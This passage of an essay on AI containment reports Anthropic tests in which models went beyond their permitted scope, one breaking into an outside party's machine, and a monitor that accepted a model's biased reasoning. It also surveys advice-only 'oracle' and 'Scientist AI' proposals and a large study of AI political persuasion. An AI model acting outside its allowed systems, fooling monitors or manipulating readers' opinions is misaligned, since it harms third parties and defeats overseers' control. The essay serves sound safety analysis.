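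The research model's decision to stop offers limited reassurance. When Anthropic reran the session from the moment the model recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases. The researchers note that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may well stop eventually, but they couldn't tell whether this one would have.

The same September review added a fourth incident, from January, which brings the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to end the run, but the harness's command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the rest of the session, and between attempts it broke into a machine that belonged to an outside party. If the first attempt to stop had worked, the incident would not have happened. The research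 model behaved similarly in a rerun. When the researchers offered it a way to end the task without a penalty, it took the offer every time within four turns of losing its target.

These findings suggest some fairly easy improvements to harnesses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises test designers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false and makes real computers look simulated, but the instruction still applies.

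Where the limit appears in the context matters too. When a reminder of which systems were in scope came last in the context, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of reruns. When three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent. A harness could repeat the limits before each risky step, but even at 90 percent, this would not reliably keep the model within them.

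Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know how often they would take such actions on real systems.

Anthropic investigated its own models, using a handful of sessions and relying on other models to grade most of the results. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate with wide access to records and staff. The three models can be compared only loosely because each had a different exercise. Still, in all three main incidents, the model had evidence about its target that did not change its action, for somewhat different reasons. Better information would probably have saved PocketOS's database,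 but in these tests the dependable protection would have been a closed network, which Anthropic agrees would have prevented all of the incidents.

### Systems that only give advice

If these models could only have written suggestions, a person would have had to carry out each step, and an engineer at PocketOS might have looked up the volume before deleting it. Several researchers have proposed this kind of arrangement for very capable AI.

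In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They thought it would probably be safer than an AI free to act in the world, but still dangerous, partly because its answers could manipulate the people questioning it. They therefore looked at ways to restrict its contact with people as well as machines.

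Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI could become very capable as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, without anyone building a single agent that pursues long-term goals. Some of these services would act rather than only give advice. People would keep control of the larger aims, as they do with the bounded services in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*.

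A more recent paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part, the world model, produces theories that could explain the available data. A second part answers questions by estimating the probability of an answer given those theories. Because several theories may fit the same data, the system should report low confidence when they disagree.

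Bengio and colleagues define agency as the ability to change the world in order to achieve goals, and they want to avoid training their system to have such goals. Taking the tools away from a current model might not be enough, because a model trained to get results could still pursue them through its answers. They would train their system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on the system's effect on the real world.

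They acknowledge that even a system with no goals can influence people. If it predicts who will win an election, the prediction may change how people vote. One of their remedies is to have the system answer as though it didn't exist or had no effect on events. Another is to have a second copy check the answers and withhold any that would have an unacceptable influence.

They also want to use the Scientist AI as a check on agents. When an agent proposes an action, the system would estimate the probability of harm, and other software would block the action if

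P(harm | action, context) > τ

where τ is the highest risk that people are willing to accept. In the PocketOS case, such a check would have had the same bare identifier to work from. It couldn't have known what the volume held. But if it had put the chance that this was live data at even 5 percent, and τ were 1 percent, it would have blocked the deletion until someone found out. An honest estimate of uncertainty may be more useful here than a confident guess.

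This was a research plan when Bengio and colleagues published it, and its success depends largely on whether the system's estimates would be accurate. They argue that more computing power would bring the system closer to the correct probabilities, whereas it seems to make current models more prone to deception. The biased reasoning of Mythos 5 shows why they want a checker with no stake in the task. In Anthropic's tests, one of its monitoring systems read that reasoning and accepted that the environment was simulated, so it would have missed the incident.

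### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that advice-only systems will lose out to agents for two reasons. First, a system that waits for a person to read and carry out each suggestion is slower and more expensive than one that acts directly, so a company that insists on advice-only systems will fall behind competitors that don't. Second, a system that can choose which experiments to run, what data to collect and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that only processes what people give it, so agents would also give better advice.

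Developments since then fit the economic argument quite well. In Stein's study, tools that change things went from a minority of MCP downloads to a majority. Coding assistants that once suggested a few lines now run for hours. But the argument only predicts what people will build under competition and doesn't establish what is safe. Governments and companies sometimes give up speed for safety, for example by requiring a doctor to sign a prescription that a computer could issue. And the Scientist AI doesn't have to replace agents to be useful if it works as a check on them.

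Another objection is that people may carry out advice without examining it. In Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts, the testers usually approved a plainly dangerous command from an agent. Someone who copies a chatbot's suggested command into a shell makes much the same decision. If the reader doesn't check the advice, the advice-only system is in effect an agent that uses the reader as a slow and expensive tool. Advice can also cause more ordinary harm, as when Air Canada's chatbot, which only answered questions, gave a wrong answer that cost a customer money.

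### How much a conversation can change

Persuasion is a deeper problem for advice-only systems, because its target is the person reading the advice. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of it so far. Its three experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK.

Participants first rated how far they agreed with statements about an issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model by text for between 2 and 10 turns. In the main group, the researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Afterwards the participants rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is

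average rating afterwards with persuasion − average rating afterwards without it

where the second figure comes from a control group whose members had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still get paid, but the conversations lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average.

The most persuasive model was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points and Grok-3 by 9.1. These are large effects for a short conversation about politics. Some participants in the study instead read a 200-word message written by a model. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a message from it.

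Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

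Tailoring arguments to each person made little difference in this study, though many people have worried that AI will persuade this way. The method in the second row is perhaps more worrying. It raised the effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. The method adds software that selects among replies, without retraining the model that writes them, so an operator could make a chatbot considerably more persuasive by changing only the harness.

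The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers used a model and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 of these claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A participant who asked for evidence could therefore have ended up more convinced and worse informed.

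A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on readers' opinions remained, and nobody can restore their earlier opinions from a backup.

The experiment has limits. The researchers paid the participants and told the models to persuade them, which an ordinary adviser wouldn't be trying to do. They measured stated opinions rather than votes or purchases, and the newest models they tested date from early 2025. The results show that a text-only system can change people's minds when its operator wants it to, but not that a system built to inform people will do so by accident. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model without tools cannot act.

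Limiting a model to advice protects some targets much better than others. If a model recommends deleting a storage volume, the recommendation itself doesn't change the database, and an engineer can check what the volume holds and decline. But when a model argues for a political position, the argument has its effect as the person reads it, so there is no later step at which anyone could block it.
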